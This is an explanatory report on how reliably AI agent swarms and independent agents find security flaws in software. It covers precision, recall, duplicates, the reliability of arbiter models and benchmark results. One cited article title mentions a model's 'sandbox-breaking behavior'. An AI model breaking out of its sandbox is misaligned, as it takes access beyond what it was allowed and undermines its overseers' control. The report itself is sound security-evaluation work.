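# How reliable are AI agent swarms at finding real security flaws in AI systems?

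## What an AI security audit produces and how its reliability is measured

In an AI security audit, AI agents do most of the searching for security flaws in a program's code. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading files, running tools, looking at the results and choosing its next step. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools, divides the code among the agents and collects what they write. In some audits, many agents work in parallel with no contact between them. In others, the agents exchange messages and share work as a group called a swarm.

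An AI security audit produces a list of suspected flaws, which is often very long. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, had counted 37,966 suspected flaws in open-source software by November 2, 2026, and had reported 5,087 to the people who maintain the code. The reliability of such a list depends on how many entries are real, how many are duplicates, how serious they are and how much the agents missed. An audit can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

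### Security flaws and ordinary bugs

A bug is any behaviour that a program's developers did not intend. A security flaw, or vulnerability, is a weakness that somebody can use against the program or its users. NIST, the US standards agency, defines a vulnerability in its glossary as any weakness that a "threat source" could exploit or trigger. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the main public catalogue of known flaws, also require harm, meaning that secret data leaks, someone alters data without permission, or a service stops working. For example, a page that shows the wrong date has a bug, while one that shows a customer another customer's messages has a vulnerability.

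Whether a finding is a vulnerability often depends on the project's threat model, which states the attackers and actions the project is meant to defend against. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which supports open-source projects such as Kubernetes, gives the example of software that requires root access, meaning full control of the machine. If such a program lets its user do something privileged, there is no vulnerability, because the user could already do it.

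In May 2026, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received five findings that an AI system had marked as confirmed. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) reports that after some hours of checking, they accepted one as a vulnerability, of low severity. Three were false positives describing shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions, and the maintainers judged the other "just a bug".

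### What AI infrastructure consists of

AI infrastructure is the software that trains, serves, connects and runs AI models. In *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 688 such projects from the code-hosting site GitHub and sorted them by main function. More than half, 373, orchestrate agents by connecting a model to tools, data and other agents. Another 149 serve models, which means loading a model and answering requests to it. There are 75 that fetch documents and data for models to use, and 63 that evaluate or monitor models. Only 21 are training frameworks and platforms, but they received 8.6% of the stars GitHub users gave the whole collection, so a flaw in one of them may affect many people.

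This software is an attractive target because it combines outside input with wide permissions. Dong and colleagues describe how a user may upload an add-on for a model or point to a file on a remote server, and the software then fetches the data, loads it and launches commands. These flaws are in the code around the model, so they are a different problem from a model giving harmful answers. The CVE Program's rules don't allow a flaw to be given or refused an entry solely because the technology is AI.

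### One finding from search to advisory

In a hypothetical example, a model server, which runs a model and answers requests over a network, should let only administrators delete stored models. An agent reading the code notices a second route to the delete function that seems to lack the permission check.

At this point the finding is a candidate. In the glossary to its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) uses the word for every distinct crash or hypothesis its models produce, before anyone has sorted them. The agent may be wrong; for example, the check it reported as missing could be in another file.

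Other agents may have found the same flaw, so someone has to remove duplicates. That requires a rule for what counts as one flaw. The CVE Program treats two problems as separate if developers could fix either one without fixing the other. If a memory overrun happens only when a number has first grown too large for its storage, the two problems count as one flaw. Products that share the same faulty code share one entry, but the same mistake in independently written code gets an entry for each product. Duplicates can also go unnoticed until much later. In November 2026 Anthropic lowered three of its published totals, mainly because many findings it had already reported duplicated others of its own.

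Next, the checker tries to verify the flaw by reproducing it, ideally with a proof of concept, which is an input or program that demonstrates the flaw when run. For the model server, this could be a request from an ordinary account that deletes a test model. The demonstration has to work on the real program. CNCF warns that models often write code resembling the application and attack that instead, and it considers this a hint that the application itself is not vulnerable.

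The checker then rates severity, usually as low, medium, high or critical. The missing check is more severe if strangers on the internet can reach the model server than if only a few colleagues can. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human*, severity depends on deployment, privilege boundaries and an attack's preconditions, which are hard to judge from source code.

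Security teams sort reports by whether they are real, new and serious, a process called triage. They used to be able to use writing quality as a shortcut, because a well-written report usually came from somebody who had done careful work. According to *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), language models have weakened that signal, since anyone can now produce a report in the expected form with plausible error logs.

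A finding that survives goes privately to the maintainer, the person responsible for the project and often an unpaid volunteer. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency issued with partner agencies, advises software suppliers to publish a policy for receiving such reports and to define how they will triage and repair flaws. CNCF wants a clear explanation, a proof of concept and a severity rating before a report reaches the developer who will write the fix. The maintainer may still reject the finding, or accept it and release a patch, which protects users only once they install it.

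The advisory, a public record of the flaw, comes last. A CVE record has a unique number, lists at least one product that is or may be affected, and gives the type or cause of the flaw where the issuer knows it. Organisations authorised by the CVE Program, many of them software suppliers, issue these records. A GitHub Security Advisory (GHSA) is a similar notice on GitHub, which hosts much open-source code. One flaw can have both, so counting identifiers may count it twice. Some maintainers release a fix without publishing either kind of notice.

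An advisory is good evidence that a flaw is real, but not proof. Under the CVE Program's rules, an issuing organisation that cannot reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort should err on the side of assigning a number. It can later mark the record as disputed, or reject it because it is a duplicate or no vulnerability exists.

### The measures, and an example with 200 reports

A true positive is a candidate that a checker confirms as a real flaw, and a false positive is one that turns out not to be. Precision is the share of checked reports that are true positives. Recall is the share of the code's flaws that the auditor finds. The duplicate rate is the share of reports that repeat a flaw already reported. Severity error is the share of confirmed flaws whose severity the auditor and the checker rate differently. The size and direction of severity errors also matter, because a list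 full of inflated ratings leads maintainers to do the wrong work first.

Suppose the model server's code contains 75 real flaws, and an audit produces 200 reports. Of these reports, 120 describe real flaws, but they cover only 30 distinct ones.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision by report | 120 real reports ÷ 200 reports | 60% |
| Distinct flaws per report | 30 flaws ÷ 200 reports | 15% |
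| Duplicates among real reports | 90 repeats ÷ 120 real reports | 75% |
| Recall | 30 flaws found ÷ 75 flaws present | 40% |

All four figures are correct, so a vendor could truthfully advertise the first even though the maintainer has to deal with the second. The maintainer reads between six and seven reports for each flaw worth fixing, and 45 flaws remain in the code.

Precision here is the share of reports that are real, while recall is the share of flaws found, so dividing the 120 real reports by the 75 flaws would give an impossible recall of 160%. Merging duplicates can also lower precision. If the auditor combined its repeats perfectly before sending anything, the 120 real reports would shrink to 30, while the 80 false ones, supposing they all differ, would remain. Precision would fall from 60% to 27% (30 of 110), although the maintainer would have a shorter list and still learn of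 the same 30 flaws. A precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the auditor removed duplicates first.

The choice of test code can also determine a score in advance. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) describes an experiment that used only vulnerable code. No alarm could be false, so precision was guaranteed to be 100%, and the experiment could measure only recall.

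Many studies report neither measure. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers on security agents. About a third gave precision, recall or a score combining the two, and 12% gave error rates such as the share of false alarms. Roughly half reported whether the agent completed a set task. This measure is reasonable for an agent told to repair a known flaw, but a maintainer cannot use it to estimate how many false reports to expect. Only 18% checked whether repeated runs or changed settings led to the same conclusions.

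### Why recall is hard to know

The number 75 came from the invented example. Nobody knows the equivalent number for real code, because a list of known flaws includes only those people have found so far.

Researchers get around this by testing agents against a partial set of known flaws. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) used flaws in Airbnb's code that outside researchers, hired testers and Airbnb's engineers had reported, and that the company had confirmed and fixed. Each flaw had to be present just before its fix and absent just after. The agent received the earlier version of the code without being told whether it contained a flaw. A second model then judged whether acting on the agent's findings would have substantially mitigated the known flaw.

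Comparing an agent's findings with a list of known flaws measures recall on those flaws, but not precision. In one case, the agent missed the known flaw, which exposed private messages, but reported eight problems with missing permission checks in the same service. All eight might be genuine. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri do not count unmatched findings as false positives because their list is "incomplete by construction".

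Another way to estimate missed flaws is to check a sample of what the auditor passed over. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) does this for skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend what an agent can do. The researchers examined samples of the skills that their screening tool had excluded, counted the vulnerable ones and extrapolated to all the excluded skills. They estimated that the tool had missed about 39 vulnerable skills, with a range of 24 to 64, and that its recall was about 89%. The estimate is useful, but it depends on the reviewers' ability, because a flaw they cannot recognise is counted as neither found nor missed.

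### Who decides that a finding is valid

Precision depends just as much on who or what checks the findings. In an Anthropic experiment with a team of agents, a separate arbiter agent decided whether each submitted flaw was new and valid, so "valid" there means that a model accepted it. The true positive rate on Anthropic's public dashboard is based on the verdicts of outside security firms, whose staff reproduce each issue. For curl, the project's maintainers decided whether the reported flaws were valid.

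The same finding can meet one of these standards and fail another. Anthropic counts a flaw as a true positive if the firm confirms it, even when someone had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it because it falls outside the project's threat model. This is defensible because the firm judges the report before the maintainer sees it. But a maintainer may consider the same report noise. If the model server's maintainers rejected 20 of the 120 real reports for these reasons, precision would drop from 60% to 50%, even though the code and the audit were the same.

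Confirmation by a model is the cheapest of the three methods and needs the most care. The researchers in the agent skills study tried replacing their own review of 848 flagged cases with a language model. When the model read the whole function around each suspected flaw, 66.5% of the cases it accepted were real flaws, and it rejected more than a third of the real flaws. The researchers went back to reviewing every case by hand.

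### Crashes and broken permissions

For some flaws, much of the checking can be done by an oracle, an automatic test that shows whether a flaw was triggered. The best-known oracles detect memory errors. AddressSanitizer, for instance, watches a running program and raises an alarm when the program reads or writes memory it should not touch. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, write that such tools separate real memory bugs from invented ones perfectly. An agent that claims a memory error can test the claim by running the program with one of these tools. The alarm does not show whether an attacker could reach that code in practice, or how much damage would follow.

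Logic flaws usually trigger no such alarm. In the invented model server, the delete function works exactly as written, so nothing crashes or signals an error when the wrong person sends the request. To call this a flaw, a checker has to know who should have had permission, and that information has to come from the documentation, the threat model or the maintainers. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their near-perfect ability to validate findings does not extend to logic bugs.

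Most published measurements come from general open-source software, such as browsers, operating systems and media libraries, and far fewer come from AI systems. The main test by Dong and colleagues examined AI infrastructure and produced 31 candidates. Much of the general software is written in C and C++, where memory errors are common and oracles work well. Python is the main language in 356 of the 688 AI projects that Dong and colleagues collected, and ordinary Python code rarely has such errors. The flaws they found recurring across projects include bypassed access controls, servers that fetch addresses chosen by an attacker, and unsafe loading of model files. A memory-error detector would miss most of these, so an auditor's high precision on crashes in C code is weak evidence of how well it would do on a model server.

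## How a swarm of agents searches code, compared with agents working alone

The simplest way to audit a large amount of code is to divide it among agents that work independently and in parallel. Anthropic does this in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing widely used software, in which Claude Mythos Preview has scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Every part listed for review has an agent responsible for it, but the agents cannot share what they learn, such as a mistake the developers tend to repeat.

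### The 45-agent experiment

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a test of whether agents find more flaws when they can communicate. A swarm of 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, a simulated computer where it could run programs without disturbing the others, and all of them could post on a shared forum. They received the same prompt to find vulnerabilities and chose for themselves where to look. They also reviewed one another's findings before an arbiter agent ruled on whether each was new and valid.

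For comparison, the researchers ran independent agents in parallel, using the same model. They assigned each agent a different section of code and told the agents to concentrate on the core directories, which hold each project's main code.

The table gives the results for Claude Mythos Preview. Developers measure a model's output in tokens, which are word fragments. The per-flaw figures are calculated from the published totals, and the core-directory figures are based on counting "roughly half" of the swarm's flaws as exactly half.

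| | Swarm | Independent parallel agents |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens produced | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Flaws the other method missed | 254 | 9 |
| Tokens per flaw | about 102,000 | about 310,000 |
| Flaws in the core directories | about 133 | 21 |
| Tokens per flaw in the core directories | about 203,000 | about 310,000 |

The swarm found more than twelve times as many flaws as the independent agents, but most of this gap has little to do with coordination. The swarm ran for longer and produced about four times as many tokens, so it found about three times as many flaws per token. It could also search anywhere, and about half of the flaws it found were in places where the independent agents were told not to concentrate. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw within the core directories.

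The swarm still does somewhat better in the last row of the table, which counts all its tokens, including those it used outside the core directories. But the independent agents' figure is based on only 21 flaws. With 32, they would have matched the swarm.

In the longer run, the swarm found 266 flaws at a roughly constant rate until the researchers stopped it, so there were probably more to find. Some other models also keep finding flaws when they have a larger budget. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) counted the distinct bugs that models found in 12 parts of Windows as their token budget grew. In the last million tokens of each search, Opus found 14 more bugs in total, Kimi found eight, GLM five and Luna none. The independent agents in Anthropic's experiment might also have found more than 21 flaws with a larger budget, although they had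 less code to search.

Tokens per flaw is a rough measure of efficiency, because an auditor can use many tokens either checking a difficult flaw carefully or rereading the same file. Lu and Chen (2026), in *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, studied 200 records of agents trying to produce working proofs of concept. Success and cost varied widely between agents, and higher spending did not consistently bring better results.

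A second swarm, running on Claude Opus 4.8, found 41 flaws. Independent agents on the same model found 14, and the swarm found only three of those. The choice of model therefore affected the swarm's results much more (266 flaws against 41) than the independent agents' (21 against 14). A more capable model may gain more from being free to choose its targets, but two models are too few to establish this.

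### How many of the 266 are real

The swarm's count of 266 depends on the arbiter's judgement, and Anthropic does not report what share of either method's findings human reviewers confirmed as real. It describes the arbiter's role in judging the swarm's submissions, but does not say how the independent agents' 21 findings were checked. If the checks differed, the comparison between the two counts is also uncertain.

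If only two-thirds of the flaws the arbiter accepted were real, as with the model reviewer in the study of agent skills, the swarm's list would contain about 177 real flaws and 89 false positives. The arbiter may have been much more reliable than that reviewer, since the agents could run code on their virtual machines, but the experiment doesn't show what share of the accepted flaws were real.

A model's verdict on the same code can also change from one run to the next. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten runs of an auditor on the same version of Pillow, an image-handling library, with identical settings. Every run started from the same list of suspicious places in the code, and a language model judged which were flaws. Each run reported between 125 and 147 findings. Together the runs reported 243 distinct findings, of which only 56 appeared in every run. When a finding was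 missing from a run, the model had nearly always examined that place and dismissed it as a false positive. An arbiter this inconsistent would accept a different list if it judged the swarm's submissions again.

The same work found that verdicts on candidates judged together in one batch were not fully independent. Ten verdicts from one batch therefore provide less evidence than ten separate judgements, because one mistaken line of reasoning can affect several of them.

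### The nine flaws that the swarm missed

The swarm missed nine of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, even though it could search the same directories and produced four times as many tokens. If those 21 were a fair sample of the flaws in the core directories, the swarm's recall there would be 57%, with a plausible range of about 37% to 76% because the sample is so small. The real figure may well be lower than 57%, because both groups ran on the same model, and a flaw that is easy for one group to find is likely to be easy for the other.

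Anthropic calls the two methods "largely complementary" because only 12 flaws appeared on both lists. That may overstate the difference between the methods, since an auditor that repeats its own search also produces a different list. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) compared the confirmed flaws from two runs of the same scan with each of a range of models. Depending on the model, 35% to 83% of the flaws found in either run were found in both. If the two runs found the same number of flaws, the second found 52% to 91% of the flaws from the first.

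The swarm's 57% is near the bottom of that range. One would expect a swarm with four times the tokens to be nearer the top, so the difference in method probably did matter, but ordinary variation between runs could explain much of the disagreement. In *HoF-Bench* (2026), a test on 95 published flaws that AI systems originally discovered, results also varied between runs. On average, a single pass found 68% of the flaws that the same model found in four passes.

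Comparing lists of reported vulnerabilities can also understate how much two methods have in common. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) compared two tools that Google uses on the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript: a fuzzer, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs, and an auditor based on a language model. The overlap between their reported vulnerabilities was 25%. When Groß tested more directly which vulnerabilities each tool could find, the estimated overlap rose to about 60%. A similar test of the swarm would point its agents at the files containing the nine missed flaws. If the agents then found most of those flaws, the problem would be where the swarm had searched.

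When agents choose their own targets, they may all skip a dull but important file. This is a problem for someone who needs to know that an audit covered a whole system. Assigning files to agents avoids it, although an agent can still read a file and miss the flaw in it.

### The case for coordination

Whether agents benefit from communicating depends on the task. *s³* (2026), a paper on training groups of agents to cooperate, distinguishes tasks where any agent could find the answer alone from tasks where each agent holds information that the others need.

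Most searching for flaws belongs to the first group, where independent agents are already effective. If each of *N* agents independently has probability *p* of finding a particular flaw, the probability that at least one of them finds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For example, if a single agent finds a flaw 5% of the time, at least one of 45 agents will find it about 90% of the time. Communication is worthwhile only if it improves on this, for example by keeping agents from repeating one another's work or by letting them use one another's discoveries.

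In the 45-agent swarm, for example, the agents concentrated on the places where they expected to find flaws most easily, built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. In an audit of a model server, one agent might write a program that lists every network request the server accepts, and all the others could use it. Anthropic predicts that such specialisation and coordination will come to dominate uncoordinated search.

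The experiment is weak evidence for that prediction because it changed several things at once. The swarm's agents could talk to each other, choose where to look and use a larger budget, and they went through peer review. An agent working alone could choose its own targets too. To isolate the effect of communication, researchers would need to give 45 isolated agents the same prompt, freedom and number of tokens as the swarm.

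A physics study came closer to such a test. In *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026), a swarm and a set of isolated agents looked for better versions of an unusual electronic state, with the same brief, quota and tools. The swarm did better. The paper's explanation is that the swarm's agents searched more widely, combined ideas and built on one another's findings. But adding agents did not always help. On one of the study's two physical models, the best score rose from 7.06 with five agents to 10.56 with 18, and then only to 10.76 with 48. On the other, five agents scored 16.29 and 48 agents scored 16.05. The agents also had a numerical score to improve, so they could easily see which ideas were worth copying, whereas agents looking for a missing permission check have no such score.

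Searching more widely may not help much in a security audit either. Across the 84 searches in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, the number of bugs found had almost no correlation with the number of functions the model inspected (−0.04) and a weak positive correlation with how often it ran tests on a virtual machine (+0.29). These correlations do not establish a cause, but they suggest that a swarm gains little from reading more code alone. More elaborate methods can also do worse than simple ones. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) reports that, of four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, the simplest worked best.

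The case for letting agents communicate is stronger when the evidence for a flaw is scattered. Suppose one agent has read the model server's documentation and knows that only administrators may delete models, while another has found a way to reach the delete function without a permission check. Neither has enough to report a flaw, but a single message between them would be enough. Adding more independent agents would help only if one of them happened to read both parts.

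Messages between agents also add work. If each of *N* agents sends one message to all the others, the swarm must deliver *N*(*N* − 1) messages, which is 12 for four agents and 1,980 for 45. Agents then use part of their budget to read messages, many of them irrelevant to their own work.

*Mjolnir* (2026), a system for auditing the firmware and chip designs on which a device's security depends, combines file-by-file auditing with shared knowledge. One agent, the Project Expert, first surveys the whole project and writes a summary that includes the project's trust boundaries, the points where data passes from a less trusted part to a more trusted one. Other agents then audit one source file at a time and ask the Project Expert when they need to know about the rest of the project. Every file gets an auditor, and the auditors can share knowledge without having to follow a forum, but a mistake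 in the summary could reach all of them.

### Agents that make the same mistakes

The calculation that gave 45 agents a 90% chance of finding a flaw assumed their attempts were independent. If all 45 make the same choices, the chance stays at 5%, because the other 44 only repeat the first agent's search. Real swarms fall between these extremes, and several of Anthropic's other experiments suggest that agents built on the same model can be very similar.

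In one experiment, a swarm had to build a computer game, and 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their branch of the code the same name. In another, the researchers asked agents to write short fiction without suggesting a subject, and several chose the same title, "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In a third, each agent in a swarm had to create something impressive, and more than half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned one another.

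In an audit, this tendency would lead many agents to search the same obvious places and overlook the same unusual flaw. A forum can help if agents use it to divide up the work, but they do not always do so, as the ray tracers and compilers show. Using different models may also help, since they often report different flaws. In research by the security company Echo, reported in IT Business Net's *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026), three models agreed on only one of 121 potential issues. However, the gain can be modest. In *HoF-Bench*, one pass from each of four leading models would find an expected 68 of the 95 flaws, while four passes of the best single model found 65.

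When agents discuss a question, they can also overlook information that only one of them has. Anthropic tested this by having groups of four agents discuss and vote on two options, such as two investments. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the worse option, but individual agents held other facts that, taken into account, showed the other option was better. Over 400 trials per model, a majority chose the better option about 85% of the time in groups running on Claude Mythos 5. Groups on the other models did so in only 17% to 36% of trials, which is worse than choosing by coin toss. A single agent given all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups failed at sharing and weighing the evidence.

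The same thing could happen when a swarm reviews a report about the model server. Three reviewers have read only the code and see a delete function that works as written. The fourth has read the documentation and knows that the request should have been refused. If the fourth reviewer doesn't mention this, or gives way to the others, the swarm discards a real flaw. Many agents can also endorse a flaw that does not exist.

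Agents must also decide how far to trust one another. In another test, an agent made decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could catch the liar by noticing contradictions, but nobody warned it that a scout might be unreliable. Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time even as the lies became more frequent, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Honest mistakes can also mislead a swarm, because if one agent misses a flaw and posts that it found nothing in a directory, the others may skip that directory.

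These problems affected the 45-agent audit less than they would a more tightly connected team. Anthropic notes that the agents did not rely directly on one another's work, so one agent's miss did not undermine another's search. The game-building swarms had to combine their code and struggled to do so. As the number of agents rose from 10 to 80, the share of proposed changes accepted into the shared code fell, and it fell steeply for the two oldest models. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts by having each agent work mainly on its own files. Only Sonnet 5's agents shared files extensively and still got most of their changes accepted. Prompts that assigned roles or appointed one agent as chief executive made little difference.

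### Larger swarms and newer models

Models have improved since the August experiment, so its totals are a poor guide to how many flaws a swarm would find now. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Firefox maker Mozilla, as saying that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the vulnerability discovery metrics of Mythos 5.1 across their respective scans. But a gain from a better model does not show whether the agents should work together.

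Swarms have also grown larger. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. An earlier team of dozens of agents, directed by a researcher, had taken 11 days and used three times as many output tokens. No researcher steered the larger team, but it started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 results from the earlier proof. One agent led the other 999, and they used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work.

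Agents in a large swarm can lose track of the project's state. This made the agents' first attempts fail in the earlier project, and a platform that recorded which pieces still needed proof solved the problem. An audit could use a similar record to show which files agents have examined and which none has opened. When agents shared a single machine, more than half of the 100-agent runs also had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out, so Martin and colleagues gave each of the 1,000 agents its own isolated environment.

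The proof is weaker evidence about whether a security swarm of this size would produce reliable findings. A proof checker tests every step, so agents can build on each other's results without trusting them, and a mistaken argument cannot enter the finished proof even if many agents believe it. A memory-error detector provides a similar test for one class of security flaw. For a missing permission check, the swarm still depends on its agents' judgement, and adding more copies of the same model may only repeat the same error.

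## How many known flaws AI auditors find

Researchers measure recall by testing whether an auditor can rediscover known flaws in old code, as Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri did at Airbnb. They must first decide what counts as a rediscovery. The strictest tests require an input that triggers the flaw, while others accept a report that names the right place in the code. In the most lenient tests, the auditor only has to say whether a short piece of code is vulnerable, so it can score a point for the wrong reason. Recall figures from different tests are therefore not directly comparable.

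### Remembered flaws and unrepresentative samples

A model may already know the answers to a test built from known flaws, because language models learn from public text and code, including advisories, patches and discussions of old flaws. A model that saw a patch in training may recognise the flawed code without working out the flaw. Its score then overstates how well it would do on new or private code, a problem researchers call contamination.

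One defence is to use only flaws made public after the models' training data ends. *Will It Mythos?* (2026), a small test on the blog *I've done some things*, uses nine flaws that its developer believes are recent enough. But this made the sample less representative, because Claude Mythos had discovered all nine. The developer also kept only flaws that a leading model could explain when pointed directly at them, which excluded any too subtle for current models. *HoF-Bench* has a similar limitation, since AI systems also discovered its 95 flaws.

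The mix of flaw types also affects the score. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on several types of flaw. In Java programs, it found 90% of the path traversal flaws, which let an attacker reach files outside a permitted folder. It found only 36% of the use-after-free errors, in which a C or C++ program uses memory it has already released.

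### Rediscovering 21 logic bugs

In December 2026, Anthropic published a test of how well its models find logic bugs, in which software breaks a rule about how it should work. Developers often leave these rules, called invariants, unwritten. According to *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026), the test used 21 bugs disclosed between 2016 and 2026. Nine came from the database engine SQLite, eight from the image library image-png, three from the compression tool zstd and one from Brotli, another compression tool.

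The model received the unpatched source code and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. After the run, a grader ran the inputs on both the unpatched and the patched program. If the two programs gave different outputs or return values for any input, the bug counted as rediscovered. This method lets researchers check whether an input triggers a logic bug, but only if the bug already has a patch. The researchers assumed that a model whose input triggered the bug had also understood which rule the code broke.

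The researchers compared four methods using Claude Mythos 5. In agentic code review, the model reads the code and looks for mistakes. In an informal correctness proof, it tries to show that the code obeys its rules, and a gap in the argument may expose a bug. The other two combine the model with older techniques. One uses fuzzing, and the other uses symbolic execution, which treats inputs as unknowns and calculates which values would send the program down each path. The model had to infer the invariant from the code in the blind trials, while the researchers supplied it in the informed trials.

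| Method | Bugs found blind | Bugs found when told the invariant |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 of 21 | 13 by reading the code, 2 of them confirmed by the engine |
| Fuzzing | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |

Mythos 5 could find nearly every bug when given the rule the code broke, so its main difficulty was working out what the code was supposed to do. The informed scores are not realistic estimates of recall, because anyone who can state the broken rule already knows roughly what to look for. But maintainers can write down many rules before an audit. For the hypothetical model server, the one-line rule "only administrators may delete stored models" gives the agent something definite to check on every route to the delete function.

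The poor results for fuzzing are not surprising, since logic bugs rarely set off the alarms that a fuzzer relies on.

The blind score for code review is a recall of 52%, but with only 21 bugs, the plausible range is about 32% to 72%. Seventeen of the bugs come from just two projects. The researchers ran each method three times per bug and counted a bug as found if any run succeeded. A model with a 30% chance of finding a bug in one run has a 66% chance over three, so someone who runs the audit once should expect to find fewer bugs. The test does not measure precision, since a model could submit 999 useless inputs and one good one without lowering its score.

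Some of these bugs had been public for years, so the researchers also checked for memorisation. They asked each of the nine models in the study about all 21 bugs without providing the source code. This can catch a model that can describe a bug from memory, but it may miss one that recognises the bug only when it sees the code. A separate round of testing provides better evidence that the methods do not depend on memory. In that round, the team found previously undisclosed bugs in macOS, the Rust compiler, the Linux component that checks small programs before they run in the kernel, and the security project Caliptra.

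### Searching whole projects for 265 flaws

Li and colleagues ran a larger test with 265 known flaws, 110 in C and C++ and 155 in Java. The flaws were of eight types, including memory errors, path traversal and command injection. A tool got credit for a flaw only if it reported the labelled place in the code.

The study compared two general coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with five specialised detectors that use a language model within a fixed sequence of steps. IRIS, for example, uses a model to identify functions that handle untrusted data, then passes the results to CodeQL, a traditional analyser that searches code using hand-written rules. The researchers also tested CodeQL alone and three other traditional analysers.

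The table adds up the results for each type of flaw. Claude Code ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Codex and the specialised detectors ran on GPT-5.4. The totals differ because some tools handle only certain languages or types of flaw.

| Tool | Known flaws found | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 192 of 265 | 72% | 31% |
| Codex | 165 of 265 | 62% | 46% |
| INFERROI (specialised, resource leaks only) | 33 of 50 | 66% | 20% |
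| IRIS (specialised) | 33 of 105 | 31% | 7% |
| CodeQL (traditional) | 37 of 265 | 14% | 3% |
| LLMDFA (specialised) | 1 of 39 | 3% | 20% |
| RepoAudit (specialised) | 2 of 110 | 2% | 3% |
| KNighter (specialised) | 0 of 110 | 0% | no warnings |

The general agents found far more flaws than most of the specialised detectors, even when both used the same model. Codex found 66 of the 110 flaws in C and C++, while RepoAudit found two. Codex could search the project freely and change its approach. RepoAudit has the model describe paths through the code in a set format, and its later steps fail if a description is incomplete. In an earlier version of the study, which left out the general agents, detectors based on language models found an average of only 21% of the known flaws in C and C++ and 34% in Java.

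The precision figures are probably too low, because Li and colleagues counted a warning about a known vulnerable file as false if it did not match a known flaw, even though it might describe a real but unrecorded one.

Recall may be too high because all 265 flaws came from published collections, which the models may have seen in training. The researchers turned off internet search for the agents. They found no explicit reliance on vulnerability descriptions or patches in the session records, but a model can use something it remembers without writing it down.

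### Why the agents miss flaws

Claude Code and Codex together missed 89 flaws in C and C++ code, counting a flaw twice if both missed it. Li and colleagues attribute 80 of these misses to the agents either not recognising what a project's own functions do or not examining the relevant places where the code calls those functions.

For example, both agents missed a memory leak in a file of more than 17,000 lines. A memory leak occurs when a program reserves memory and never releases it. Both agents searched the file for functions that might reserve memory, but neither identified the project's own function for doing so, so they had no reason to check whether the program later released that memory. The flaws that the agents missed tended to be in longer files.

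To test this explanation, the researchers gave four tools a complete list of the functions that reserve and release memory in each project. They then repeated the search for 50 memory leaks.

| Tool | Recall without the list | Recall with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 80% | 96% |
| Codex | 68% | 90% |
| CodeQL | 6% | 56% |
| RepoAudit | 0% | 48% |

The gains fit the results of the logic-bug test, where Mythos 5 did much better when given the invariant. In both cases, the auditor could analyse the code well enough but lacked a fact about the project. Maintainers may therefore be able to raise recall by supplying facts like these, such as a list of the functions in a model server that check permissions. CodeQL and RepoAudit still missed about half of the leaks, so a list cannot make up for weak analysis.

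### False alarms in current code

Li and colleagues also ran the tools on 24 current projects or parts of projects, including sections of Linux and the automation server Jenkins. Since nobody had a list of the flaws in this code, they measured the false discovery rate, which is the share of checked warnings that were false, or one minus precision.

Codex gave 44 warnings, of which nine (20%) were judged false. Claude Code gave 131, of which 103 (79%) were judged false. Codex therefore reported more apparently real flaws (35 against 28) with a third as many warnings. Claude Code had found more of the known flaws, so a team that chose its auditor by that measure would have picked the one that did worse here.

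Codex may have done better because it checked more carefully. For each warning, it made about 32 tool calls (such as searching the code or opening a file), compared with about 21 for Claude Code. But the two agents ran on different models, so the comparison doesn't show how much the extra checking helped.

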